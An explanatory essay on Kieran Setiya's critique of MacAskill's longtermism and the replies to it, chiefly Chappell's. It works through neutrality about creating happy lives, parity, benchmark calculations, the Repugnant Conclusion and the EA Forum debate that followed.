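# Effective altruist replies to Kieran Setiya's review of What We Owe the Future

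## Setiya's objection to longtermism

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defines longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral priorities today. He is also a leading figure in the effective altruism movement. In *What We Owe the Past*, Logos quotes his description of effective altruists as people who use evidence and argument to find out how they can help others most, and then act on what they find.

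Kieran Setiya, a professor of philosophy at MIT, reviewed William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* for *Boston Review* in August 2022. *The New Moral Mathematics* argues that MacAskill's conclusions rest on contentious claims in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with how many people there should be and how well off they should be. Richard Yetter Chappell, an associate professor of philosophy who is sympathetic to effective altruism, wrote one of the replies. He also wrote *Objections to utilitarianism and responses* (2023) with MacAskill and Darius Meissner.

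MacAskill summarizes his case in a few short premises, which Baggini quotes at the start of another review, *Save the Children's Children*: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. Setiya remarks that most people who worry about climate change would accept all of this, but he disputes MacAskill's conclusion that we should do what we can to make future civilization big. A reader can agree that we should make future people's lives go better without agreeing that we should ensure there are more of them. MacAskill recognizes how much this difference matters. Crooked Timber, an academic group blog, quotes his remark that population ethics "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation."

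### The arithmetic

Setiya starts from the number of people who could live in the future. About 8 billion people are alive now, and a typical mammalian species lasts around a million years. Suppose humanity survives for another million years at even a tenth of its present numbers, with 800 million people alive at any one time and each living for about a century. There would then be 8 trillion future people, a thousand times as many as are alive today.

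Now suppose someone can either save a million lives today or lower the probability of premature extinction by 0.0001 percent, which is one chance in a million. The standard way to value an uncertain benefit is to multiply its size by its probability:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

The tiny reduction in risk is worth 8 million lives in expectation, eight times as many as the alternative, so the longtermist should choose it and let the million die. The two options would be tied if the reduction were one in eight million.

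Setiya presents this first as a result of utilitarianism, the theory that we must always maximize total expected well-being. On that theory, it would even be right to kill a million people for the same cut in risk, if doing so had no other bad effects. Setiya grants that effective altruists need not be utilitarians. Their "bounded altruism" respects other people's rights and lets them favour themselves and those they love. But expected well-being still governs the part of life they set aside for doing good, such as the tenth of income that members of Giving What We Can, which MacAskill co-founded in 2009, pledge to charity. Someone who would never kill for the sake of the future might still direct all their donations to preventing extinction rather than saving lives now.

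The million people in the comparison already exist and will die without help, while nearly all of the 8 trillion will never exist if humanity ends early. Setiya challenges the assumption behind the multiplication, that a life that never begins is the same kind of loss as a life cut short.

### World peace, near-extinction and extinction

Setiya illustrates the assumption with a comparison that Derek Parfit, the founder of modern population ethics, made famous in 1984. It involves three outcomes, which are (1) world peace, (2) the death of 99 percent of the world's population, and (3) human extinction. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order. But in a passage of the review that the philosopher Katie Steele quotes in *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022), Setiya says that many people would see a greater gap between (1) and (2) than between (2) and (3), while the longtermist sees the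 reverse.

Setiya's own figures show why. With 8 billion people alive, going from (1) to (2) costs 7.92 billion lives. Going from (2) to (3) costs the remaining 80 million, and also the 8 trillion people who would have descended from them, supposing that the survivors recover. Counted like that, the second loss is about a thousand times the first. Take the unborn out of the count and the second loss shrinks to about a hundredth of the first. The same events come out in opposite orders of seriousness depending on whether the people who never exist belong in the sum. (Steele argues that a believer in neutrality cannot do the subtraction quite so cleanly.)

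Setiya thinks this ranking has affected the tone of the whole book. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *Population ethics*, he finds it alarming "how little he [MacAskill] is alarmed". A study MacAskill commissioned concluded that society would probably survive even a nuclear war that killed 99 percent of people, and MacAskill is also fairly confident that humanity would survive seven degrees of warming or more. He adds that even at fifteen degrees the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. Setiya replies that temperatures were last six degrees above the preindustrial level 251 million years ago, during an extinction that wiped out more than 90 percent of species. His main argument does not depend on this point about climate science, but the dispute shows how the ranking works in practice, since someone chiefly concerned with the future trillions would be greatly reassured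 to learn that a catastrophe would leave survivors.

### What neutrality removes

Setiya's alternative is neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good enough life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the view its slogan in 1973, when he wrote that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. The words "in itself" set aside benefits to other people, which still count as usual. For example, a child may delight its parents or grow up to cure a disease. The view is limited to lives that are "good enough" because almost no one is neutral about creating a life of unrelieved misery. Steele states the view more exactly, as the claim that there is a range of well-being within which an added life makes no difference to the value of the world. In the version closest to the ordinary intuition, the range has no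 upper limit and starts at the point where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

Setiya defends this view partly by distinguishing between judgments made before and after a person is born. In lines that the magazine City Journal quotes, he writes that once someone is born, you should welcome their existence as a good thing, but it does not follow that you should have seen it beforehand as an improvement in the world. Steele mentions a fuller account along these lines, from the philosophers Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel, on which our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on there being someone who will bear the benefit. We have reason to make a person's life go well if they are going to exist, but nobody misses out if that person never comes to exist.

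Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position close to this one, on which human extinction makes things neither better nor worse, other things being equal, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Roberts also notes that the philosopher Jeff McMahan, to whom the paper responds, comments on the division between people for and against procreation but doesn't estimate how many hold this third view. Setiya's use of "many" has a similar weakness. He reports how the gaps seem to people, himself included, but his example will not persuade a reader to whom extinction seems far worse than the loss of 99 percent.

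If we grant neutrality, the extra lives do not by themselves make the world better, so a small risk of losing them no longer outweighs everything else. In the second passage that Steele quotes, Setiya concludes that "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". He says we may still be doing much less than we should about lethal pandemics, nuclear war, or value lock-in, MacAskill's term for one set of values becoming entrenched for a very long time. But he thinks the right amount of concern is much closer to common sense than MacAskill supposes. In his view, we should care about improving the lives of those who will exist, or about the fate of those who will be worse off, and not about the number of good lives.

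Setiya put the positive side a little differently in a talk that December, which Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022) summarizes. Instead of counting lives, he proposed caring about "the continuation of the human story". Mere survival would not be enough, because humanity still has injustice and ignorance to overcome, and creativity and a capacity for love to realize. This gives him a reason to mind extinction that the review's formula about those who will exist does not obviously supply. The reason need not grow with population. A human story with 8 trillion more characters is not a thousand times more worth continuing than one with 8 billion just because it has more characters, so Setiya can mind extinction without multiplying value by the number of future lives.

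### MacAskill's consistency argument

MacAskill anticipated an appeal to neutrality, and argues in his book that the view contradicts itself. A couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or a child with a somewhat better life. If adding a good life is neutral, then having no child is exactly as good as having either child. Two things that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other, so the two lives would be equally good additions to the world. But adding the second life is better, because that life is better and nobody else is affected.

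Setiya replies that the argument misreads neutrality, which holds that childlessness and parenthood are on a par, not that they are equally good. When two options are on a par, neither is better, and a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. He compares this to choosing a career, an analogy he calls frivolous. Being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever the pay.

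Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, illustrates the same test with Einstein and Bach. Suppose neither was the greater genius. If they had been exactly equal, a slightly improved Bach, one who lived to finish *The Art of Fugue*, would have been a greater genius than Einstein. That seems wrong, so they were not exactly equal. They were also not incomparable, in the way that one person's height and another's intelligence are, because Einstein was a greater genius than some composers and Bach was a greater genius than some scientists.

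Steele gives a small example that shows how this bears on population. The numbers are people's levels of well-being, and a dash means that the third person never exists:

- A = (2, 3, –)
- B = (2, 3, 4)
- C = (2, 3, 5)

On neutrality A is on a par with B, and A is on a par with C. C is nevertheless better than B, because the third person exists in both and is better off in C. If "on a par" meant "exactly as good", this would be the contradiction MacAskill describes. With parity there is none, since two outcomes can each be on a par with a third and still differ in value. (A reader on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, would later charge that this breaks transitivity.)

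It is possible to check that the pattern is coherent. Nebel sets out a rule, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, for comparing populations of different sizes. Choose a benchmark level *c*, subtract it from each person's well-being, and add up the results. Do this for every benchmark in some range. One outcome is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high on every benchmark. Nebel discusses a limited range; letting it run from zero upwards without end gives neutrality about all good lives. Three benchmarks are enough to show what happens:

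| Benchmark *c* | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | C, B, A |
| 4.5 | −4 | −4.5 | −3.5 | C, A, B |
| 6 | −7 | −9 | −8 | A, C, B |

A beats B on some benchmarks and loses to it on others, so neither is better. The same is true of A and C, but C beats B by exactly 1 on every benchmark. MacAskill's argument therefore refutes neutrality understood as exact equality, but not neutrality understood as parity. According to Steele, all parties agree with the philosopher John Broome, neutrality's best-known critic, that the view has to take the parity form, so Setiya did not invent it to evade the argument.

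It is harder to say whether added lives really are on a par with their absence, and the career analogy is weak here. Nebel reports Broome's objection that parity normally arises where different values conflict. His example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and staying at home to care for his mother. Patriotism and love favour different choices, and neither can be measured exactly against the other. Philosophy and poetry plausibly differ in a similar way. But a world with one more happy person contains more of the same value, and nothing in it is worse. City Journal's reviewer makes the same point more simply, asking how adding something good, and nothing bad, could fail to be an improvement.

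Defenders of the benchmark rule can say that each benchmark is itself a respect in which one population may be better than another. Nebel finds this ad hoc. If a pundit rates one president above another, that is not itself a respect in which the first is better, and Nebel thinks the same is true of coming out ahead on one benchmark. He concludes that a mere difference in numbers does not produce parity. If he is right, Setiya has shown that neutrality is consistent but still needs to explain why it should be true. The most likely source of an explanation is the conditional reasons that Frick and Nebel himself later described.

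### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

Setiya also objects to the implications of counting extra lives. The simplest theory that counts them is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whether from better lives or more of them. The longtermist's arithmetic follows directly from this view. The view also leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for a large population with excellent lives (world A, unrelated to the A above), there is some vast population with lives barely worth living (world Z) that is better.

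Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion units of well-being. More than a trillion people at level 1 would have a larger total, so on the total view their world is better, even though each of their lives is barely worth living.

One can reach the same conclusion without assuming the total view. Nebel presents Parfit's argument in two steps. World A has ten billion people at well-being level 100. World A+ adds 990 billion people at level 1 and leaves the original people as they were. A+ seems at least as good as A, since the only change is the addition of lives worth living. World Z has the same population as A+, but everyone is at level 2. The average in A+ is 1.99, so Z has more well-being in total and on average, and shares it equally. Z therefore seems better than A+. If it is, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A. Chang (2022), in *How to avoid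 the repugnant conclusion*, records that Parfit thought a related argument for the conclusion, which runs along a continuum of populations, raised a puzzle that needed solving.

Neutrality blocks the argument at its first step. The 990 billion extra lives make A+ on a par with A, which is weaker than making it at least as good, so the argument doesn't show that Z is better than A. This is an attraction of neutrality. Setiya uses the Repugnant Conclusion as a reason to give up the total view. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell says that Setiya does this quickly, and objects that the total view and neutrality are not the only options.

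## Chappell's case that neutrality costs more than it saves

In *Puzzles for Everyone*, his reply on the EA Forum, Chappell argues that the hard cases of population ethics are problems for every complete moral theory, though people often treat them as problems for utilitarianism alone. Any such theory needs an account of beneficence (our reasons to do good for others) and of how to act under uncertainty. A theory that also recognizes rights and promises still has to weigh the quantity of life against its quality. Chappell counts the lack of an answer as an omission, warning that "gaps in a theory shouldn't be mistaken for solutions".

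If every theory has drawbacks, a critic can't refute one just by pointing to a drawback, but has to show that another theory does better. Chappell's example comes from decision theory, where Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless about tiny chances of enormous payoffs, it is so timid that it passes up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or its rankings are not transitive. Setiya's calculation about the million lives and the one-in-a-million chance is a puzzle of this kind, which he avoids by not counting the 8 trillion unborn people. But suppose the 8 trillion will exist whatever we do, and the one-in-a-million chance is a chance of saving them all from early death. The expected number of lives saved is again 8 million, and neutrality doesn't help, since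 nobody's existence is at stake.

*Puzzles for Everyone* also contains two specific complaints about the review. In one, Chappell objects that Setiya offers a false choice between total utilitarianism and neutrality. This is only partly fair, since Setiya allows for the bounded altruism of people who are not utilitarians. But when he discusses the value of extra lives, he presents the total view and neutrality as the alternatives. Someone can reject the total view and still think that excellent lives improve the world, so the complaint holds for the value of populations but not for morality as a whole.

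Chappell also complains that Setiya mentions no drawbacks of neutrality. Setiya does answer one objection, MacAskill's consistency argument, and he acknowledges that neutrality makes extinction only slightly worse than near-extinction. But he treats this as a point in neutrality's favour, because he says many people already believe it. Chappell thinks the low value neutrality puts on humanity's future is its worst feature.

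### The barren rock

Chappell writes that, on neutrality, utopia is "no better than a barren, lifeless rock" in prospect, meaning before anyone exists to enjoy it. On the benchmark rule, a universe where nobody ever lives always scores zero. A utopia of ten billion people at level 100 scores above zero on every benchmark below 100 and below zero on every benchmark above 100, so neither universe is better than the other.

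A neutralist has to accept this. They can repeat Setiya's points about parity and about welcoming people once they are born, but neither satisfies Chappell. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), a paper that cites Setiya's review, Chappell calls such views "quasi-nihilistic" and argues that full respect for our children means seeing their lives as valuable absolutely, not only on condition that they exist. He has compared the conditional view to promising, where you should keep any promise you make, but that is no reason to make promises. He finds this a bleak way to think of persons. Someone who accepts Frick's account of conditional reasons could agree with the comparison without finding it bleak.

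Chappell does not expect to convert someone who doesn't think utopia is better than the rock. In a comment under *Puzzles for Everyone*, he says he assumes his readers do think so, and that there is eventually no further argument to offer anyone who doesn't. So his case rests on an intuition as much as Setiya's does. Setiya cares about the continuation of the human story, but that doesn't obviously help his case here, because a universe in which humans never evolved has no story to continue.

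### The party

The next case adds a benefit for the living. Chappell argues that, on neutrality, a good enough party for existing people could more than make up for the extinction of everyone who would have come later. Some readers may not mind this, he remarks, since they are invited. He therefore asks them to imagine Cleopatra making the decision millennia ago, when the people who lost out would have included all of us. (Readers on the forum disputed whether that is a fair test.)

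Whether neutrality has this implication depends on the version. Suppose ten people are alive at level 80, and a thousand more will follow at the same level unless the ten hold a party that raises them to 90 and ends the human line. Someone who leaves the unborn out of the count altogether sees a gain of 100 units and no loss, and must call the party an improvement. Parity gives a different result:

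| Benchmark *c* | The future continues | Party, then extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70,700 | 800 |
| 100 | −20,200 | −100 |

The future scores higher on the low benchmark and the party scores higher on the high one, so neither outcome is better. The party would have to raise each of the ten above level 8,080 to score higher on every benchmark, and it would then be better on the total view too. A neutralist who relies on parity, as Setiya does against MacAskill, can therefore deny that an ordinary party more than compensates for extinction. But they still can't say the party is worse, so this reply is unlikely to reassure anyone troubled by Chappell's version.

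### Roberts on losses that count

Roberts discusses the philosopher Jonathan Glover's infertility pill, a case much like the party. The pill makes life as good as possible for everyone now alive but leaves them all infertile. In Roberts's figures, existing people have a wellbeing of 10 if they take it. If many of them refuse, existing people have a wellbeing of 8, and a great many later people will live at 10. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse. Since it is better for everyone who already exists, he reasons that it must be worse because of the people who will never exist, and that those people must matter for their own sakes.

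Roberts agrees that merely possible people have moral status and that a good life benefits the person who gets it. But she points out that McMahan needs a further premise, that a person's loss counts against an outcome even if the person never exists in that outcome. Her alternative, the "loss distinction thesis", is that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who sustains it does or will exist there. If a car hits a child, the child exists in the world where the accident happens, so the loss counts against that world. A child who is never conceived misses out on a good life only in a world that doesn't contain the child, so that loss doesn't count. A miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, so creating one makes things worse.

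Roberts's view answers the charge of nihilism more directly than parity does. Chappell accuses neutralists of failing to value persons fully, but Roberts gives possible people the same moral status as actual ones and distinguishes only between their losses. In the version of neutrality she sets out, adding a happy person is neutral provided that no available outcome would be better still for that person. This restriction deals with MacAskill's consistency argument without appealing to parity. In Steele's example, where the third person is absent from A, at 4 in B and at 5 in C, Roberts can say that C is exactly as good as A and that B is worse than both. However, the ranking of B against A then depends on whether C is available.

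However, her argument against McMahan is about the burden of proof. She shows that he can't derive the badness of extinction from his premises without assuming that her thesis is false. Chappell starts from the verdict about the rock instead of deriving the badness of extinction, and a reader who shares that verdict already has a reason to reject the loss distinction thesis.

Chappell adds another cost in a footnote. If miserable lives count against an outcome and happy lives count for nothing, voluntary extinction seems to be the best possible outcome, because it removes the risk of misery and sacrifices nothing that matters. Roberts answers a similar case from McMahan, in which we can populate a distant planet with many people at level 10 and far fewer at −10. She argues that we may populate it, since each possible person has a good chance of a good life, and we would accept such a gamble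 on behalf of our own child. But she also holds that the resulting world is worse than the one where the planet stays empty. That goes further than the barren rock verdict, since it ranks the rock above a planet of mostly happy people. (On the benchmark rule the two would be on a par.)

Roberts also worries about the opposing view. If extinction is the worst thing that can happen, it may be right to make everyone's life much worse for even a tiny chance that humanity survives forever.

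### World A and world Z

Chappell also argues that neutrality doesn't deliver the verdict people want about the Repugnant Conclusion, that A is better than Z. If A again has ten billion people at level 100 and Z has a trillion at level 2, then on benchmark 0 Z totals two trillion and A one trillion. On benchmark 2, A totals 980 billion and Z totals zero. Because the ranking depends on the benchmark, the two worlds are on a par, so neutrality implies only that Z is not better.

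In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell expects a theory of population to imply both that utopia is better than world Z and that utopia is better than a barren rock. He concedes that the total view doesn't imply the first, but it does imply the second, while neutrality implies neither.

Some neutralists can do better than this if everyone in A would also exist in Z. Each of them would fall from 100 to 2, and on the loss distinction thesis those losses count against Z, while nobody who exists in A would have been better off in Z. This explains why it would be bad to turn A into Z. It doesn't help if the two populations have no one in common, as when we choose between two distant futures.

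### Quantity and quality within one life

Chappell's last argument is that the same puzzle arises for a single person. Suppose a century in utopia is worth 100 units a year, or 10,000 in all. A life of drab moments, each worth a thousandth of a unit, passes that total after ten million moments. The drab life doesn't seem better for the person who lives it, but neutrality can't explain why. Someone who was neutral about extra good time would have to hold that early death is harmless and that years of bliss are merely on a par with dying now, which hardly anyone believes.

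We therefore need some other way of balancing quantity and quality within a life. Chappell argues that if there is a principled way to do this, we can presumably apply it to populations too and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If there isn't, everyone has to accept some repugnant implications. Either way, we gain nothing by denying that new lives have value.

A neutralist can resist the last step by replying that someone who dies early loses the extra years, while someone who is never conceived does not exist to lose anything, so it is consistent to be neutral about new lives but not about new moments. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, reasons in the opposite direction, from death to existence. He starts from an asymmetry in the value of early death, explains it using conditional goods, and extends the explanation to show how a miserable life could be worse for a person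 than never existing even though a happy life is not better. Chappell's argument still weakens one reason for neutrality. If the neutralist needs a separate solution for the drab life, and that solution would also work for world Z, the Repugnant Conclusion no longer supports neutrality. Setiya would then have to rely on the thought that nobody misses out by not being born.

### Critical range and variable value views

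Chappell mentions two kinds of theory that improve on neutrality. One is the critical range view, on which adding lives is neutral only within a limited band of well-being, and good above it. Suppose the band runs from 0 to 10. World A is still on a par with Z, because Z is better on benchmark 0 and A is better on benchmark 2. But utopia is now better than the rock on every benchmark in the range, since its people have a well-being of 100. This view does as well as neutrality on the Repugnant Conclusion and better at comparing utopia with the rock.

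If the band starts a little higher, at 3, A beats Z outright. Chappell is therefore slightly too pessimistic when he suggests that only a variable value view could give both verdicts, or possibly perfectionism, which gives special weight to the best things in life. But the higher band has the ugly consequence that adding a life at level 2 would make the world worse, even though that life is worth living. Adding a hundred such lives would be worse than adding one life of misery at −10.

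On a variable value view, the value an extra life adds depends on how many lives there already are. For example, a toy formula can multiply average well-being by *n*/(*n* + 10), where *n* is the population in billions. The fraction never reaches 1, so extra people add less and less. World A scores 100 × 10/20 = 50. World Z scores a little under 2, a limit it can never reach however large it grows, and the rock scores 0. These scores give both verdicts Chappell wants.

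The problem arises with very large populations, where the score is close to the average. If a trillion people are at level 100 and a trillion more are added at level 50, the score falls from 99 to about 75, although everyone added has a good life. If the first trillion are at −100 and the second at −50, the score rises, although everyone added is miserable. Other formulas may avoid this problem, but Chappell doesn't supply one. He admits in *Puzzles for Everyone* that critical range and variable value views have "significant costs and limitations", and that he is far from confident that a tweak will work. This fits poorly with his remark that people who think neutrality is an acceptable general solution are "deluding themselves".

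### Stronger and weaker reasons

Total utilitarians treat creating a happy person as interchangeable with making an existing person happier by the same amount. Chappell agrees that this is wrong, since someone who lets a child drown can't make up for it by resolving to have another. Chappell therefore proposes that we have strong person-directed reasons to benefit people who already exist, and weaker impersonal reasons to make the world better, including by adding good lives. Both kinds of reason support giving an existing person a treat, but only impersonal reasons support creating someone new and giving them the same treat.

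Chappell argues that weak reasons can add up when enough is at stake, so avoiding extinction should be a very high priority even for people who reject total utilitarianism. How high depends on how much we discount the value of adding lives, and he doesn't give a figure. If adding a good life counts for a tenth as much as saving one, the one-in-a-million chance of preserving the future in Setiya's example is worth 800,000 lives, and we should save the million people instead. Setiya's conclusion holds at any weight below an eighth. But the step from near-extinction to extinction remains a greater loss than the deaths of 99 percent of the living until the weight falls to about a thousandth. So someone who holds the hybrid view could think that losing the future would be far worse than those deaths and still agree with Setiya about where to donate.

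Roberts objects to views of this sort because their defenders tend not to say how many new lives would outweigh a loss to an existing person. If the number is twenty, she asks, would having twenty more children make up for mistreating the one you have? She thinks no number would. Chappell can agree that a parent must not do this, since he allows partiality to limit what we must sacrifice for possible people. But he can't agree with Roberts that the numbers are irrelevant, because his case against extinction depends on them.

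McMahan, whom Roberts quotes, sees a dilemma about how strong the reason to create a well-off person is. If it is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe, but if it is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

Chappell answers the second half by comparing pregnancy with organ donation. You may keep both kidneys even though someone on dialysis needs one, and nobody concludes that the patient's life has no value. Pregnancy imposes more on the body than losing a kidney does, so the right to refuse it is at least as strong. We can therefore value future people without having a duty to procreate. In the comments on *Puzzles for Everyone*, he adds that it would be "horrifying, not satisfying" to protect bodily autonomy by denying the value of people who need transplants.

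The comparison shows that a couple's freedom to remain childless doesn't prove neutrality. But it doesn't refute the neutralist's stronger claim that a possible child's happiness gives the couple no reason at all to have the child, not even one they may set aside. That freedom also protects only people's bodies. A government that could bring about more good lives just by paying willing parents would not impose on anyone's body, and on Chappell's view those lives would have to be weighed against the other good uses of the money.

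## The EA Forum debate over Chappell's reply

One of the people who run the EA Forum featured *Puzzles for Everyone* on the site because it corrects the idea that only utilitarians face repugnant conclusions. The same person also recommended a critical comment by a reader named Michael, who thinks neutrality has advantages that Chappell left out. Other readers questioned Chappell's wording and examples, and one wrote a separate post denying that the puzzles are for everyone.

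### Parity and transitivity

One reader, who agrees with Chappell in rejecting Setiya's kind of neutrality, complained that Setiya's comparison of philosophers with poets ignores a violation of transitivity. A philosopher's career is on a par with a poet's, and the poet's is on a par with that of a slightly better-paid philosopher. If being on a par were transitive, the two philosophers' careers would also be on a par, but the better-paid philosopher's is better.

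Chappell defended Setiya on this point. In the last reply of the exchange, he said that the philosopher Ruth Chang, who developed the idea of parity, did not mean it to be transitive.

Chappell's answer is correct. "Better than" is transitive, like "lives further east than", but "on a par" is not, like "lives within a mile of". Two of your neighbours can each live within a mile of you, one to the east and one to the west, and still live more than a mile from each other, without making distance incoherent.

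Under the benchmark rule, one theory can contain both a transitive "better than" relation and a parity relation that is not transitive. If X scores higher than Y on every benchmark, and Y scores higher than Z on every benchmark, then X also scores higher than Z on every benchmark. Two outcomes are on a par when each scores higher than the other on some benchmarks. X can be on a par with Y, and Y with Z, even though X scores higher than Z on every benchmark, as in Steele's example.

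Because equality is transitive, the reader's complaint would succeed if two options had to be equally good whenever neither was better. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang attributes this assumption to what she calls the standard view, which ranks options only as better, worse or equally good and leaves out parity, a fourth relation.

Someone who accepts parity can also resist Parfit's continuum argument without denying that "better than" is transitive. In the argument, as Chang describes it, each population seems better than the one before it, until we reach a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. By transitivity, the last population is better than the first. But if even one population is only on a par with its predecessor, the argument fails, because parity isn't transitive. Chappell regards denying the transitivity of "better than",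 at least for uncertain prospects, as giving up on coherent theory.

Parity can allow a series of choices that leaves someone worse off. A philosopher earning $70,000 might take up poetry and later return to philosophy for $60,000. Each move was between options on a par, but the philosopher ends up in the old job with less pay. A defender of parity can tell people to remember what they gave up and refuse any move that would leave them worse off than when they started. But then whether a move is sensible depends on past choices as well as the available options. This difficulty applies to parity in general and is no worse for choices about having children than for choices about careers.

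### Protecting people from being outweighed

Michael has the opposite reaction to Chappell's party example. He suspects that it is persuasive partly because people dislike frivolity, and he points out that the living have little at stake in it. He would rather consider cases where existing people could lose their freedom, life goals, time with loved ones, or lives. On the views Chappell defends, enough new people can outweigh all of these losses; for example, if a new life counts for a tenth as much as an existing one, eleven births outweigh a death.

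Michael also thinks neutrality supports reproductive freedom in a more principled way, since a new child's happiness could never by itself make up for a parent's overall loss. But Setiya's version protects the living less than this suggests, because under the benchmark rule a death together with eleven births is on a par with no change, rather than worse.

Chappell replied that it would be "horribly evil" for the present generation to end all future life for a moderate benefit to itself. He shares Michael's intuition when people now alive would lose much more, as when new people would replace them all, and agrees that morality doesn't require such extreme sacrifices. But he explains this by partiality, or a personal prerogative to give extra weight to your own life and the lives of those close to you. He prefers this explanation to denying the value of the people who would benefit.

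Michael answered that partiality doesn't settle trade-offs between other people. Another reader developed the point through the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which adds misery to Parfit's case. World A has ten billion people at level 100, for a total of one trillion. A second world has ten billion people at −100 and three trillion at level 1, for a total of two trillion. On the total view the second world is better, even though ten billion people in it live in torment. The reader's objection also applies if the sufferers live in the distant future. It seems just as bad to let them suffer so that enough happy people can exist alongside them, and none of us can claim a prerogative on their behalf.

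Michael had listed this conclusion among the things neutrality avoids, but some versions of neutrality avoid it more fully than others. On Roberts's view, the three trillion good lives add nothing and the misery counts in full, so the second world is clearly worse than A. On the benchmark rule, the two worlds are only on a par. Michael concedes that a critical-level view, which counts an added life as good only if its welfare is above some positive level, would also avoid the conclusion.

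Chappell replied to Michael by repeating his argument from a single life, this time adding terrible suffering to the drab moments. He argued that a theory that gives quality enough weight to deal with that life would also deal with populations. But the other reader had a harder case in mind, in which the added lives are blissful. Giving quality extra weight doesn't help there, because both the suffering and the happiness are extreme. Also, within a single life, the person who suffers later enjoys the compensation, whereas in this case the sufferers get nothing.

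Chappell replied that only a committed anti-natalist, someone who thinks it wrong to bring people into existence, would regret an almost perfect world because a small proportion of its people were very unhappy. He said he strongly disagreed with such values and expected the disagreement to persist. The reader's claim was not quite so strong, but it does imply such regret if the population is large enough. Anyone who thinks no number of blissful lives could make up for a million lives of torment must accept that a civilization of a quadrillion people would be bad on balance if one in a billion of them were tormented, however wonderful everyone else's life was. Some people will accept this, and the reader thinks the choice is a practical one, since settling space would probably produce many miserable lives and even more blissful ones.

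Chappell also said that this was not Setiya's concern, and he was right, since Setiya doesn't claim that misery takes priority over any amount of happiness. But critics of *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, the paper Chappell recommended to Michael, do raise it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's Rethinking the Asymmetry* suggests that even if wonderful lives have positive value, it may not outweigh the worst parts of those same lives, such as their most intense suffering or their deaths. It also discusses Chappell's argument that people care more about preventing misery than about creating happiness because creating a wonderful life takes an enormous investment, while avoiding a miserable one takes none. One way to test this explanation is to suppose that each takes only the press of a button. Someone who still thinks preventing the miserable life matters more is not responding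 to a difference in effort.

The thread then turned to Roberts's view that Ann, who exists, must in some way take priority over Ben, who need never exist. A reader suggested that this intuition is about frustration, since depriving Ann of happiness thwarts her desires and not creating Ben thwarts nobody's. Chappell replied that Roberts would prefer giving Ann a lollipop to creating Ben and giving him one, even if Ann would not mind going without. He attributes this preference to our person-directed reasons to benefit Ann. His example counts against the frustration explanation, but it doesn't favour his own view over Roberts's, because she can say that Ann loses something in a world where Ann exists.

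Michael's remaining argument applies neutrality to desires. If your life goes well to the extent that your desires are satisfied, then someone could in principle benefit you by frustrating everything you now want, giving you strong enough new desires, and satisfying those. Neutrality about new desires rules this out. Chappell takes the problem as a reason to reject desire theories of well-being altogether. He also objects that neutrality about future desires may imply that a depressed child who temporarily wants nothing might as well die, despite having a happy life ahead.

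Michael doubted that the case was possible as described. He argued that people still have desires while they are asleep, and that a child who had lost every desire might have changed so much that the original child was already gone. Chappell answered that memories, personality and moral beliefs could preserve the child's identity. Michael still thinks the alternatives to desire theories are worse. The outcome of this exchange matters little for Setiya's position, because his neutrality is about people and does not depend on a desire theory.

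### Extinction by choice

Another reader objected to Chappell's talk of present people "extinguishing" future life. The reader argued that the word suggests killing, or a plot to make others infertile, while neutrality is only about not creating people. If the last members of a family decide not to have children, we wouldn't normally say they are extinguishing their lineage. The reader first called the word "borderline disingenuous", then withdrew any suggestion of dishonesty after Chappell protested.

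Chappell replied that we can reasonably expect the species to continue by default, and that extinction ends the potential for future life even if everyone sees it coming. The reader agreed that extinction ends this potential, but not that it extinguishes future people, since they would never have existed. The family comparison fits a party that everyone alive agrees to, but it fits much less well if some of the living want children and the others prevent them from having any.

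The same reader argued that neutrality rarely implies in practice that humanity should end. People plant trees, do science and build institutions partly because they expect civilization to continue, and much of this would lose its meaning if they knew it was about to end. Some versions of neutrality count people's wish for civilization to continue as a reason to create new people. These versions imply that humanity should end only if nobody had their own reasons for wanting it to continue. This lowers the practical stakes, but it doesn't answer Chappell's case, because he suggests that the party might be good enough to change what people want.

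### Being glad to exist

The reader also thought the Cleopatra version of the party begged the question, because not wanting to die gives others a reason not to kill you once you exist, but doesn't show that they had a reason to create you. Chappell said this missed his point, which was that we are glad we came into existence.

The reader replied that nobody would have lost anything if Cleopatra had held her party, though it is hard not to feel that we are losing something when we imagine her preventing our existence. The reader added that we can enjoy our lives and still not mind if some generation decides to be the last. The reader compared being glad to exist with being glad to be introverted or to have a strong sense of justice. On this view, you can be grateful for such a trait without thinking it important to create more people who have it.

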